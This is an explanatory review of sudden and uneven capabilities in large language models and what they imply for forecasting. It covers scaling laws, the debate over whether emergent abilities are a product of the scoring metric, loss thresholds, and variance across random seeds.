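# Sudden AI capabilities, strong mathematics and weak tool use: what they imply for forecasting

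## What counts as a sudden ability and an uneven one

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Developers have built larger and larger models, and the larger ones can answer exam questions, write software and prove theorems that the smaller ones could not. Two assumptions that would make it easier to forecast what the next models will do fail often enough to matter: that an ability grows roughly in step with the model's size, and that a model able to do hard things can also do easy ones.

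One example of a sudden ability comes from Gopher, a family of models from the AI company DeepMind, tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%. Every Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored under 30%, while the version with 280 billion scored 60%. Someone who had seen only the small models' scores would have had little reason to expect the large one's. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) collects this case and others like it.

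AI systems can help with very hard problems and still fail at easy ones. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) showed models a picture of coffee mugs and asked how many of those at the front had no steam rising from them. The answer is four, but models from several companies get it wrong. In the same year, AI systems helped produce machine-checked work on the Navier–Stokes problem and the generalized Riemann hypothesis, two of the hardest subjects in mathematics.

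### Training, loss and scale

A developer starts with a network whose parameters are random numbers. The training program feeds it a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). The program then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the token that actually followed more likely, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. The programmers specify only this learning procedure and don't write in facts such as "apples grow on trees", an example from CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University.

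Loss measures how badly the model predicts. If the model gives the true next token a probability p, the loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of p, or −ln p. The loss is 0.69 when p is one half, 4.6 when p is one in a hundred, and zero when p is one. Researchers plot the average loss over text that the model did not train on.

Scale means the size of the training run, measured by the number of parameters, the number of tokens of training text, and the computation, which for a standard model is roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law in each of the three measures, as long as the others were not limiting performance. This means that multiplying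 the scale by a given factor multiplied the loss by the same fraction each time. Doubling the parameters reduced the loss by about 5%, and on this formula halving the loss would take some nine thousand times as many parameters. The improvement was small but very regular, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

A fitted formula of this kind is called a scaling law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a common form, L = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where L is the loss, C is whichever component of scale the researcher varies, A is a constant, and α sets how fast the loss declines. L∞ is a floor on the loss, which exists because no model can fully predict what comes next in a text. The formula summarises measurements over a large but finite range, so using it beyond that range is extrapolation.

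Researchers still disagree about why the curve is so smooth. The mainstream view, as described in *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), is that the power law comes from the data, because some patterns in text are far more common than others and models learn the common ones first. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed a version of this view that bears directly on sudden abilities. They suppose that a model's knowledge comes in discrete chunks and that training adds the most frequently useful chunks first. Each chunk may arrive abruptly, but because there are very many chunks and each later one matters to less of the text, the average loss falls smoothly as a power law. They confirmed the prediction on toy datasets and found tentative support for it in real language models. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) adds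 further support, reporting that splitting a language model's loss by groups of examples reveals breakthroughs that the average had hidden.

The rival view is that the power law comes from general features of how networks learn, whatever the data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that the loss of small networks followed a power law even when they were trained on random walks through a random graph, data with no power laws in it. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) identifies a possible cause in the softmax, the function that turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities. The choice between these views matters somewhat for forecasting. If Michaud and colleagues are right, sudden gains on single skills are normal, whereas the general mechanisms need not imply such gains.

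On either view, a smooth loss curve doesn't determine the score on a particular task. Ganguli and colleagues focus their paper on this contrast. Loss falls predictably enough for a developer to plan for it, and average scores across many tasks tend to improve with it, but a specific ability can appear with little warning. They compare this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a given day.

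Any one task is a small part of everything a model predicts, so a large improvement on it can barely change the average loss. Suppose that one token in a million completes a three-digit sum, and that a larger model raises the probability of the right token from 1% to nearly 100%. Its loss on those tokens falls by 4.6, but its average loss falls by only 0.0000046, too little to see on a plot. Its accuracy on addition, meanwhile, rises from almost zero to almost 100%. OpenAI's GPT-3 models showed a similar jump. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, the 13-billion-parameter version got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%.

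### Three meanings of "emergent"

Researchers call abilities like GPT-3's addition "emergent", and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

Sometimes "emergent" means only that nobody trained the model for the ability on purpose. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) found writers using the word this way to describe numerical understanding, analogical reasoning and legal reasoning. CSET points out that nearly everything a language model can do is emergent in this sense, because developers design the learning procedure and discover the abilities afterwards. An ability can therefore be called emergent even if it grew slowly and in plain view.

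On a plot of scores against scale, "emergent" means abrupt, with performance staying near random up to some model size and then rising well above that level. The word can also mean unpredictable. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which catalogued dozens of cases, combines the two meanings. It defines an ability as emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and concludes from this that extrapolating from the smaller models would have missed it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) calls this definition the most used in the academic literature.

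Much depends on whether that "thus" is justified. Imagine five models of increasing size that multiply ten-digit numbers. Each answer has twenty digits and counts as correct only if every digit is right. Suppose also that errors in different digits are independent.

| Model | Chance that a given digit is right | Chance that all twenty are right |
|---|---|---|
| A (smallest) | 60% | 0.004% |
| B | 70% | 0.08% |
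| C | 80% | 1.2% |
| D | 90% | 12% |
| E (largest) | 99% | 82% |

The rise in the right-hand column is abrupt by any standard. A forecaster who had tested models A to C and looked only at whole answers would have predicted that model D would fail too. A forecaster who had recorded accuracy on single digits would have seen 60%, 70% and 80%, guessed 90% for the next model, raised 0.9 to the twentieth power and predicted 12% before anyone trained model D. The ability is equally sudden in both cases, but it would surprise only the first forecaster. Whether an ability is predictable therefore depends on the forecasting method. Real errors are not independent, and real tasks seldom divide so neatly into parts, so experiments are needed to find out how often a forecaster can identify a measure like single-digit accuracy in advance.

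Progress can also be surprising without a sudden jump as models scale. CSET mentions the discovery that asking a model to reason step by step can make it much better at mathematics with no further training. Forecasters who had accurately plotted every model's performance against its scale would still have missed this improvement.

Complexity science uses the word "emergence" more strictly. Krakauer and colleagues would keep it for systems that reorganise so that a simpler description is enough to predict them, as when fluid dynamics replaces the motions of single molecules. They note that this doesn't require abruptness, and they think very few of the features people report in language models have much to do with emergence in this sense. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, disagrees, arguing that these networks show the kind of emergence found in physics and biology. They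 disagree about what happens inside the network, and settling that would not by itself change any forecast date.

### Jaggedness

We judge whether an ability is sudden by comparing many models on one task. A model is jagged if its abilities across many tasks are uneven relative to what humans find easy and hard.

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 paper by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues on a field experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks within the capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-4, consultants who used the model completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those who did not. On a business case that the researchers chose because it was beyond GPT-4's capabilities, 84% of the consultants without AI found the right answer, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had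 a short introduction to prompting.

That experiment measured people working with a model. Later writers, including Kelly and colleagues, apply the phrase to what the model can do alone, and this usage is now common. Both uses take human ability as the standard of comparison. A pocket calculator is about as jagged as a machine can be, because it beats any person at long division and can do almost nothing else. This puzzles nobody because nobody expects more of it. A language model can converse, explain and prove theorems, so people expect it to have the rest of a capable person's abilities. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that a model that is very good on average can still be hard to use productively if users cannot tell where it is unreliable.

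Sudden abilities and uneven ones may have a common cause. If many skills each arrive abruptly, and at different scales, then a model tested at any given time will have some and lack others. On the account of Michaud and colleagues, the order in which skills arrive depends on how often each one helps to predict the training data, and this order need not match what people find easy. For example, people publish many proofs but rarely write down how many mugs on a table have no steam rising from them, since anyone in the room can see. The mug example is conjecture, but it suggests why the human sense of difficulty could be a poor guide to what a model will learn next.

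### Three skills inside "basic tool use"

People often contrast strong mathematics with weak "basic tool use", a term that covers several skills. A model can be good at one of these skills and bad at another.

The narrowest tool-use ability is issuing a correct tool call. The model writes a short structured request that names a tool, such as a calculator or a search engine, and gives the inputs. Another program carries out the request and returns the result as text. The model can fail by choosing the wrong tool, getting the format wrong, or guessing an answer it should have looked up.

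Computer use means operating ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. The model typically receives an image of the screen and replies with clicks and keystrokes, so it has to know what to do, read the image correctly and click in the right place. A model might be able to add an appointment to a calendar with a tool call but fail to add it through the calendar's own window.

Another ability is finishing a long job with tools, through either tool calls or the screen. Small error rates compound over many steps. If each of a hundred steps succeeds 99% of the time, failures are independent, and the model cannot repair a mistake, the whole job succeeds about 37% of the time. A model that notices and undoes its mistakes can do much better, so recovery may matter more on long jobs than the reliability of any single step.

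The mug question tests none of these directly. Kelly and colleagues gave their models no tools and a single turn to answer. A miscount is somewhat relevant to computer use, because a model that misreads photographs may well misread screens, but it doesn't show whether the model can call a calculator.

### What a forecast contains

A capability forecast has a measurable outcome, a date, and a probability. For example, a forecaster might give a 70% probability that a publicly available model will complete 90% of the tasks in a named computer-use benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) by the end of 2027. "Models will soon be good with computers" has none of these parts. One failure cannot refute a 70% forecast, but if a forecaster makes a hundred of them, about seventy should come true, and people can check that.

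A scaling law by itself supplies none of the three parts. It relates loss to scale and doesn't include dates. CSET separates two questions that a dated forecast has to answer together: what scale companies will train at next year, which is an economic question, and what a model of that scale will be able to do, which is a scientific one. The scientific question is harder because its answer can change. Wei and colleagues caution that the scale at which an ability first appears is not fixed, since better training data may bring it out in a smaller model. The outcome that is easiest to measure also may not be the one the forecaster's audience cares about. CSET suggests that predicting how benchmark results translate into effects in the world may be even harder than predicting the results.

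## Comparing models of different sizes

The simplest way to look for sudden abilities is to give models of increasing size the same test and plot their scores. Most claims about emergent abilities are based on plots like this, including the dozens of cases that Wei and colleagues catalogued in 2022. A year later, three Stanford researchers argued that many of the jumps in these plots came from the scoring method. The dispute matters for forecasting because a better scoring method might make those jumps predictable, while a real change in what models have learned might come without warning under any method.

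### The 2022 catalogue

Wei and colleagues collected published results, mainly for GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and trained no models themselves. Most of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new question. Many of the tasks came from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests for language models.

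"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" plots scores on each task against the computation used to train each model. It counts an ability as emergent if scores stay near chance and then clearly rise as computation increases. A technique, such as asking a model to reason step by step, counts as emergent if it is useless or harmful in small models and helpful in large ones.

| Ability or technique | Model family | Parameters at which it appeared | Training computation (operations) |
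|---|---|---|---|
| Writing out intermediate steps in eight-digit addition | LaMDA | 40 million | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2 × 10²² |
| Step-by-step reasoning on mathematical word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU exam, average of 57 topics | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3 × 10²³ |
| MMLU exam, 30 of the topics | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5 × 10²³ |
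| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The computation in the last row is nearly 30,000 times that in the first, so there is no single scale at which models become capable. The threshold for the same task can also vary between models. On a BIG-bench arithmetic test, GPT-3 first scored above chance at 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA did so only at 68 billion.

Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is the most instructive case for a forecaster. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when given one example. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a different architecture at a similar size. Chinchilla failed as well. Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and used about eight times GPT-3's computation, then scored well above chance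 without the suggested change of architecture. The people who knew GPT-3 best had seen no improvement as the models grew, and had drawn a reasonable but wrong conclusion about what more scale would do.

Wei and colleagues wanted to know how common such cases were, so two of them sorted all 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand. They classed 67 as emergent, 58 as improving smoothly and 45 as flat, meaning that no model beat chance. The other 40 fitted none of these categories, often because the results were too noisy or didn't track scale. No type of task stood out clearly. The team had expected many emergent tasks to involve reasoning and arithmetic, because some of the earliest examples were arithmetic, but mathematical tasks had a fairly low share of emergent cases. Tasks labelled as analogical reasoning, truthfulness or emotional understanding had some of the highest shares.

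Wei and colleagues acknowledged that their sorting involved judgement, because they had to decide what counted as "near chance". They put a task about the periodic table of elements on the smooth list, but according to Berti and colleagues, BIG-bench's creators gave it a high score for "breakthroughness", their measure of abrupt improvement.

The often-quoted total of 137 emergent abilities comes from a later list by Jason Wei, the first author, titled *137 emergent abilities of large language models*. Of these, 51 are single topics from the MMLU exam. 44 of the 51 appeared between the same two Chinchilla models, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, so they are closer to one observation about one pair of models than to 44 separate discoveries.

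### How a score can produce a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) offered a different explanation, which starts from the smooth loss curve. Suppose a model's loss on each token of an answer falls as a power law, (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and α is negative. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of getting the token right, so p = exp(−loss). As the model grows, p rises smoothly towards 1.

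As in the ten-digit multiplication example, if an answer gets credit only when all L tokens are right, and errors are independent, a model with per-token accuracy p has a p^L chance of full credit. On ten-token answers, models with p = 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 get about 0.1%, 11% and 60% right.

The same outputs compare differently when scored by the number of mistakes. The expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p), which is 5, 2 and 0.5 for the three models. Schaeffer and colleagues used a similar measure, token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer. They used the p^L formula only as an approximation.

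Multiple-choice questions need another version of the argument because the answer is a single letter. The usual scorer gives full credit if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option, and none otherwise. On a question with two options, a model that moves from 48% to 52% on the right one goes from no credit to full credit. But the average score on a test jumps only if many questions change from no credit to full credit at about the same scale, so this version explains less by itself than p^L does for long answers.

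The number of test questions matters too. A model that gets 0.1% of answers right will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten. On 10,000 questions it would get about ten right, enough to show that the ability was weak but present. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore blame small tests, along with harsh scoring and too few large models, for making smooth progress look abrupt.

Parts of this argument were already in print. The BIG-bench paper had reported that loss on a task could improve smoothly while accuracy jumped. Wei and colleagues had checked six emergent tasks in LaMDA and found that loss improved among the small models on all six, even though their scores stayed near chance. Schaeffer and colleagues added a set of falsifiable predictions.

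### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues began with GPT-3's arithmetic, because OpenAI let outsiders query its models. They asked four models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. The models showed the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits when only a fully correct answer counted, but the improvement was gradual when the same outputs were rescored by token edit distance. The researchers then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model was above chance on the strict score. Accuracy also fell with answer length roughly as p^L predicts.

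This is strong evidence about arithmetic, since only the scoring changed between the two plots. Other tasks may not behave the same way, because arithmetic has long answers made of similar parts, which suits the formula unusually well.

The BIG-bench analysis covered far more tasks but relied on published scores. If jumps belonged to particular tasks and models, they should appear under any reasonable scoring method. Schaeffer and colleagues looked for them with a formula from the BIG-bench paper, which divides the total rise in performance by the typical change from one model size to the next. Scores of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 give 4, a total rise of 40 divided by a typical step of 10. Scores of 25, 25, 26, 25 and 60 give 35, because the typical step is only 1. Of 39 scoring methods in BIG-bench, at most five produced high values. Exact match and all-or-nothing multiple-choice credit accounted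 for more than 92% of the emergent cases in Wei's hand-sorted list.

The 92% figure is less decisive than it looks, because if most BIG-bench tasks use one of those two scores, most jumps will occur under them whatever the cause. A more direct check is to score the same task in two ways. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored tasks on which LaMDA's performance had jumped under multiple-choice credit, this time using the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities the model gave and the correct answer. The jumps disappeared, though other researchers later disputed what that meant.

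"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also warns that some sudden jumps may be coincidence. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, which can be scored with about 40 metrics across about 10 model families. That makes about 88,000 combinations (the paper says about a million, which is too high). Anyone who searches that many curves will probably find a few that jump by chance.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" describes a final test designed to create jumps where nobody had reported any. Small networks were trained to compress and reconstruct photographs, and their average error fell smoothly as network size increased. Changing the score to the share of images with an error below a fixed cut-off made an "emergent" ability to reconstruct images appear. Requiring a network to classify several handwritten characters in a row without a mistake gave similar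 results. In one of these experiments, the jump was clearest when only a few network sizes were plotted. The experiments show that scoring alone can produce a convincing jump, but not how often it did so in language models.

Schaeffer and colleagues write in their paper that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but they do not claim that language models cannot have such abilities. The publicity went further, with Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, quoting Schaeffer as saying that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. The evidence supports the more cautious claim in the paper.

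### When the harsh score is the right one

Even if every jump disappeared under a score that gives partial credit, users would still care whether a model gets the whole answer right, as Jason Wei argues in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and has little use for 37, even if it is close. The same holds for a program that has to run or a proof in which each step depends on the last. For tasks like these, a score that counts only fully correct answers measures what people care about, and that score does go from near zero to high.

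Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the sudden appearance of a capability to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. Jump height grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply once the athlete can jump about a metre. A coach who knows to measure jump height can predict when this will happen. For many real tasks, nobody knows what the equivalent measure is. A long chain of reasoning fails if one step fails, and researchers may not know what the steps are until some model has completed the task.

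The argument of Schaeffer and colleagues is weakest for forecasting here, because they looked for a score that showed smooth progress on tasks models had already learned. A forecaster has to choose the score beforehand and then convert it back into the chance of a fully correct answer. Wei wrote in his reply that he had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could do this for exact-match or multiple-choice scores. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes how researchers have since used continuous scores to predict larger models' results, so the objection is now about how well and how often such predictions work.

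Wei also disputed the claim that jumps generally vanish. When LaMDA learned to turn phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, even its loss on the task showed a large kink. In the 2022 study, several jumps also appeared in scores that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which compare the words in a model's answer with those in a reference answer. Schaeffer and colleagues have a good answer to the second point, which is that these scores can still exaggerate a small improvement. BLEU looks for matching runs of one, two, three and four words and multiplies the results together, so an answer with no matching run of four words can score zero even if most of its words are right. In their simulations, BLEU and ROUGE both fell sharply when the error rate on single tokens rose from 5% to 10%. The kink in the loss is harder for them to explain, because loss is the continuous measure their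 argument starts from.

### Thresholds in loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides more serious evidence against the mirage account. It plots test scores against loss instead of model size. The researchers trained three main models, with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens from the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved and tested a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens, which gave them dozens of data points per model instead of the single point they would get from testing only the finished model. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on different amounts of the text.

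Across 12 tests, models with the same loss had about the same score, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, including reading comprehension and general knowledge, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems. On these, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed gradually. One of the other eight tests used nearly the same multiple-choice format as MMLU, so the format alone doesn't explain the delay. Du and colleagues suspect that the four tests are harder.

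To check whether the threshold came from the scoring, they replaced accuracy on MMLU and C-Eval with the probability that the model gave to the right option. This measure is continuous, but it also stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

The Brier score improved earlier, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect, but Du and colleagues argue that the early improvement did not come from answering questions better. On a test with four options, a model that always puts 100% on option A is right a quarter of the time and has an average Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better). A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Neither model has learned anything about the questions, so an improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 shows only that the model has become less overconfident. In their experiment, the score fell below 0.75 only after the loss passed the threshold.

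Du and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the rescored LaMDA results. They guess from the size of the numbers that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the Brier score by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model beat random guessing on the four tasks in the plot, and the smooth curve mostly shows small models becoming less overconfident. Wei and colleagues found something similar in 2022. On three multiple-choice tasks, the model's loss on the right and wrong answers improved together, and the two separated only at the scale where accuracy rose. A steady rise in the probability of the right answer is therefore poor evidence of progress on a multiple-choice test unless it also rises relative to the probability of the wrong answers.

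This reply seems good for MMLU, but it covers few cases. Du and colleagues applied continuous scores to only two of their four delayed tests, and both are exams. Scores also rose gradually, not abruptly, once they began to rise. This is still a problem for forecasters, because nothing in the flat part of the curve shows where it will end.

Once the threshold is known, however, a scaling law can show which other models will cross it. Du and colleagues write the loss of a model of size N, trained on a fixed amount of text, as L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the floor on the loss, and N₀ and α are constants fitted to the data, with α positive. If the threshold is η, the model crosses it when N reaches N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α). The threshold of 2.2 cannot simply be applied to other companies' models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens. Du and colleagues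 also say that larger models are not guaranteed to have further thresholds to cross.

A threshold can also follow from the design of the network. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies an artificial retrieval problem that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, cannot solve with fewer than a certain number of layers. Harder versions need more layers. The paper calls this a very strong counterargument to the mirage view, and it refutes the claim that real thresholds never occur. Wei and colleagues had speculated that a reasoning task with many steps might need a network with correspondingly many layers, but nobody can work out the minimum number for an ordinary exam question as one can for this puzzle.

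Scoring seems to explain some of the reported jumps, probably including the arithmetic ones that made the idea famous, but not others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, reaches a similar conclusion. It cites sharp changes that researchers have seen in continuous scores, in the loss on single examples and inside networks during training. According to the review, it is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in the mechanism.

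### What the plots leave out

Both sides drew curves through very few points. Wei and colleagues had 13 sizes of LaMDA and eight of GPT-3, but only four each of Gopher and Chinchilla and three of PaLM. The gaps were widest where the jumps occurred. Training computation grew about 43-fold between the two largest Gopher models and about 66-fold between the two largest Chinchilla models. A score that is near 25% on one side of such a gap and 60% on the other could have risen steadily or suddenly.

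Wei accepts that a denser series of models might show a continuous rise, since nobody expects one extra parameter to turn a failing model into a good one. He argues that the scores would still be flat up to some size, and that a forecaster who extended the flat part would be wrong. This is a correct point about predictability, but the plots cannot show how sudden the change was.

Sparse data can make a curve look smooth as easily as abrupt. The four GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested include none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) also compared only four model configurations. It fitted a straight line because a more flexible curve would have matched so few points too closely to mean much.

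Size was also rarely the only difference between models. OpenAI trained every GPT-3 model in the comparison on 300 billion tokens, and Google trained every PaLM model on 780 billion, so comparisons within those families mostly isolate the effect of size. But the LaMDA model with 137 billion parameters was trained on five times as much text as the one with 29 billion, so the extra text might explain anything that only the larger model could do.

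Comparisons between model families are even harder to interpret. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance while the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and 137-billion-parameter LaMDA did not, although PaLM had used less computation than either. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM benefited from better training data, with more computer code and more languages, and from design differences such as splitting numbers into single digits. Testing each difference separately would have cost too much. Du and colleagues cite another example, in which Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA outscored the largest GPT-3 model on MMLU with less computation because its training text was more plentiful and better filtered. A forecaster who assumed that the MMLU threshold in the GPT-3 plot depended only on size would have expected a 13-billion-parameter model to score no better than chance.

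*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends repeating a test without the solved examples in the prompt, because some of what looks like a new ability may be a better grasp of those examples. It also recommends scoring questions of different difficulty separately, since an average can hide steady progress on the easy ones.

Finally, each point on these plots usually stands for a single training run. Some BIG-bench tasks also have very few questions. One of the emergent tasks has 32, and on 32 questions with four options, a model that guesses will often score anywhere between 10% and 40%. A larger test would reduce that noise, but it would not show whether the same model, trained again from a different seed, would have acquired the ability.

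## Training the same model many times

Training starts from random parameters and usually goes through the text in a random order. The random seed determines both, so two runs that differ only in seed have the same size, data and settings. Suppose a researcher trains one small model, which fails a task, and one large model, which succeeds. These two runs can't show whether every model of the smaller size would fail or whether some could learn the skill and this one happened not to. Training the small model fifty times with different seeds would help to distinguish these explanations, because if no model of that size can learn the skill, all fifty runs will fail.

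Luck can produce very convincing jumps. Suppose that models of three sizes have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of learning a skill, that each run learns it completely or not at all, and that the runs are independent. A researcher who trains one model of each size will see one of these results:

| Result at the small, medium and large size | Chance |
|---|---|
| Fails, fails, succeeds | 40.5% |
| Fails, succeeds, succeeds | 40.5% |
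| All three fail, or all three succeed | 9% |
| A larger model fails where a smaller one succeeded | 10% |

The first two rows are clean jumps from failure to success. Each has a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.405, so the researcher sees a clean jump 81% of the time, even though the underlying chance of success rose in equal steps. The jump is equally likely to appear at either of two sizes, so two teams that each saw one would disagree half the time about the size at which the skill appears.

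### Hundreds of seeds

The example assumes that runs are all-or-nothing. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption by training small transformers from hundreds of random seeds. In their main task, the networks added long numbers, writing the answer backwards with markers to help line up the digits. The numbers had up to 35 digits in training and 40 in the test, so a network could pass only by learning a method that worked on longer numbers than it had seen. The researchers trained 200 networks at each size, varying either the number of layers (from 1 to 12) or the width, which is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token.

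At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one with high accuracy and one with low. The most common accuracy jumped at a particular size, much like the curves in the 2022 catalogue of emergent abilities. The average accuracy and the share of runs scoring above 20% mostly rose more gradually. For a second task, counting from one number to another, the researchers trained 250 networks per size. With the same data and settings, the results plotted across sizes showed a sudden jump for seed 93 and a nearly straight line for seed 205. Reusing a seed number across sizes doesn't make the runs comparable, because a small network's starting parameters have no meaningful relation to those of a larger one.

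There was also a real threshold in network size. No one-layer network could count beyond its training lengths, however wide it was. On addition, highly successful runs appeared abruptly once the networks had three layers or, in the six-layer networks, a width of 128. Zhao and colleagues call this the minimum capacity for the task, and it was below the size at which most runs succeeded. This gap is useful for forecasting because a few small models may, by chance, already have an ability that typical models will gain only later. In the worked example, ten runs at the smallest size would have a 65% chance of including at least one success.

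On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose as the networks became wider. The successful runs kept improving with width, but over part of the range fewer runs succeeded. Someone who looked only at the average would have concluded that wider networks were getting worse at counting.

An addition answer counted as correct only if every digit was right, so the scoring might have created the split between runs. To check, Zhao and colleagues measured each network's loss on the worst token of each answer and averaged it over the test. This measure has no cut-off, but the runs still formed two groups. On the counting task, the failing group was more spread out but still visible. Partial credit can therefore smooth some jumps between model sizes without removing the difference between lucky and unlucky runs of one size.

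The researchers then used two existing language models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. Because training these from scratch many times would have cost too much, they replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random parameters, using 80 different seeds, and continued training on a mixture of news text and questions from the MMLU exam. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the smaller model scored near 0%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, the copies split between scores near 0% and scores of 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or better. The larger model did so reliably at 10%.

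The split at 10% also appeared in the loss on the exam, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the copies formed a single group. Their loss on the training text did form a single smooth group, so a developer watching only that loss could not have seen that some copies had failed to learn the exam format. The experiment is weaker evidence about knowledge than the exam's name suggests, because the copies differed mainly in whether they could answer in the right format. The copies also shared most of their starting parameters, so the runs were not fully independent.

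In a third experiment, scores varied more among larger networks than among smaller ones. The networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules: move the main auxiliary verb to the front, which is correct English, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. The test used sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the second rule produces nonsense. With one mixture of training sentences, three-layer networks scored around 70%. Six-layer networks had enough capacity to apply one rule consistently. Most applied the correct rule and scored 100%, but some applied the wrong one and scored 0%.

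### Attention patterns as a cause

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen et al., June 2026) proposes a cause for this kind of split. Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, and it consists of many heads. For each token, a head divides a total weight of one among that token and the ones before it, then gathers information from them in those proportions. Early in training, a head typically spreads its weight almost evenly, whereas a sparse pattern concentrates it on a few tokens. For example, to continue the sequence "4 7 1 9, 4 7 1", one head can record which token came before each position, and another can use this to find the 9 that followed the earlier 1.

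*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why a network might learn such a pattern suddenly. In the simplest case, the right answer depends on one token in a sequence of T. The network starts by giving that token an attention weight of only 1/T, so the useful signal is faint and the rest of the network is slow to learn how to use it. Until the network has learned something about using the token, training does not shift attention towards it. After that, paying more attention to the token and using it better reinforce each other, and the loss falls quickly after a long plateau. The length of the plateau is roughly proportional to T√d, where d is the number of values that represent each token, and it halves if the important token appears twice in each sequence. In more realistic small transformers, the researchers found similar plateaus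 but different exponents.

Baherwani and colleagues looked for the same process in the Pythia language models. They used models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size and copies saved throughout training. Their tasks included repeating a string, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence was receiving something. Each task was a single prompt, and they counted a skill as acquired once the model ranked the correct next token first.

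Some of the smaller models never learned to repeat the string, but all ten runs at 160 million and at 410 million parameters did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied widely between seeds. In the runs examined closely, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between consecutive saved copies, as several attention heads changed from nearly even attention to recognisable patterns. For most of the training run, saved copies were 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens, so a rise spread over a billion tokens would look instantaneous.

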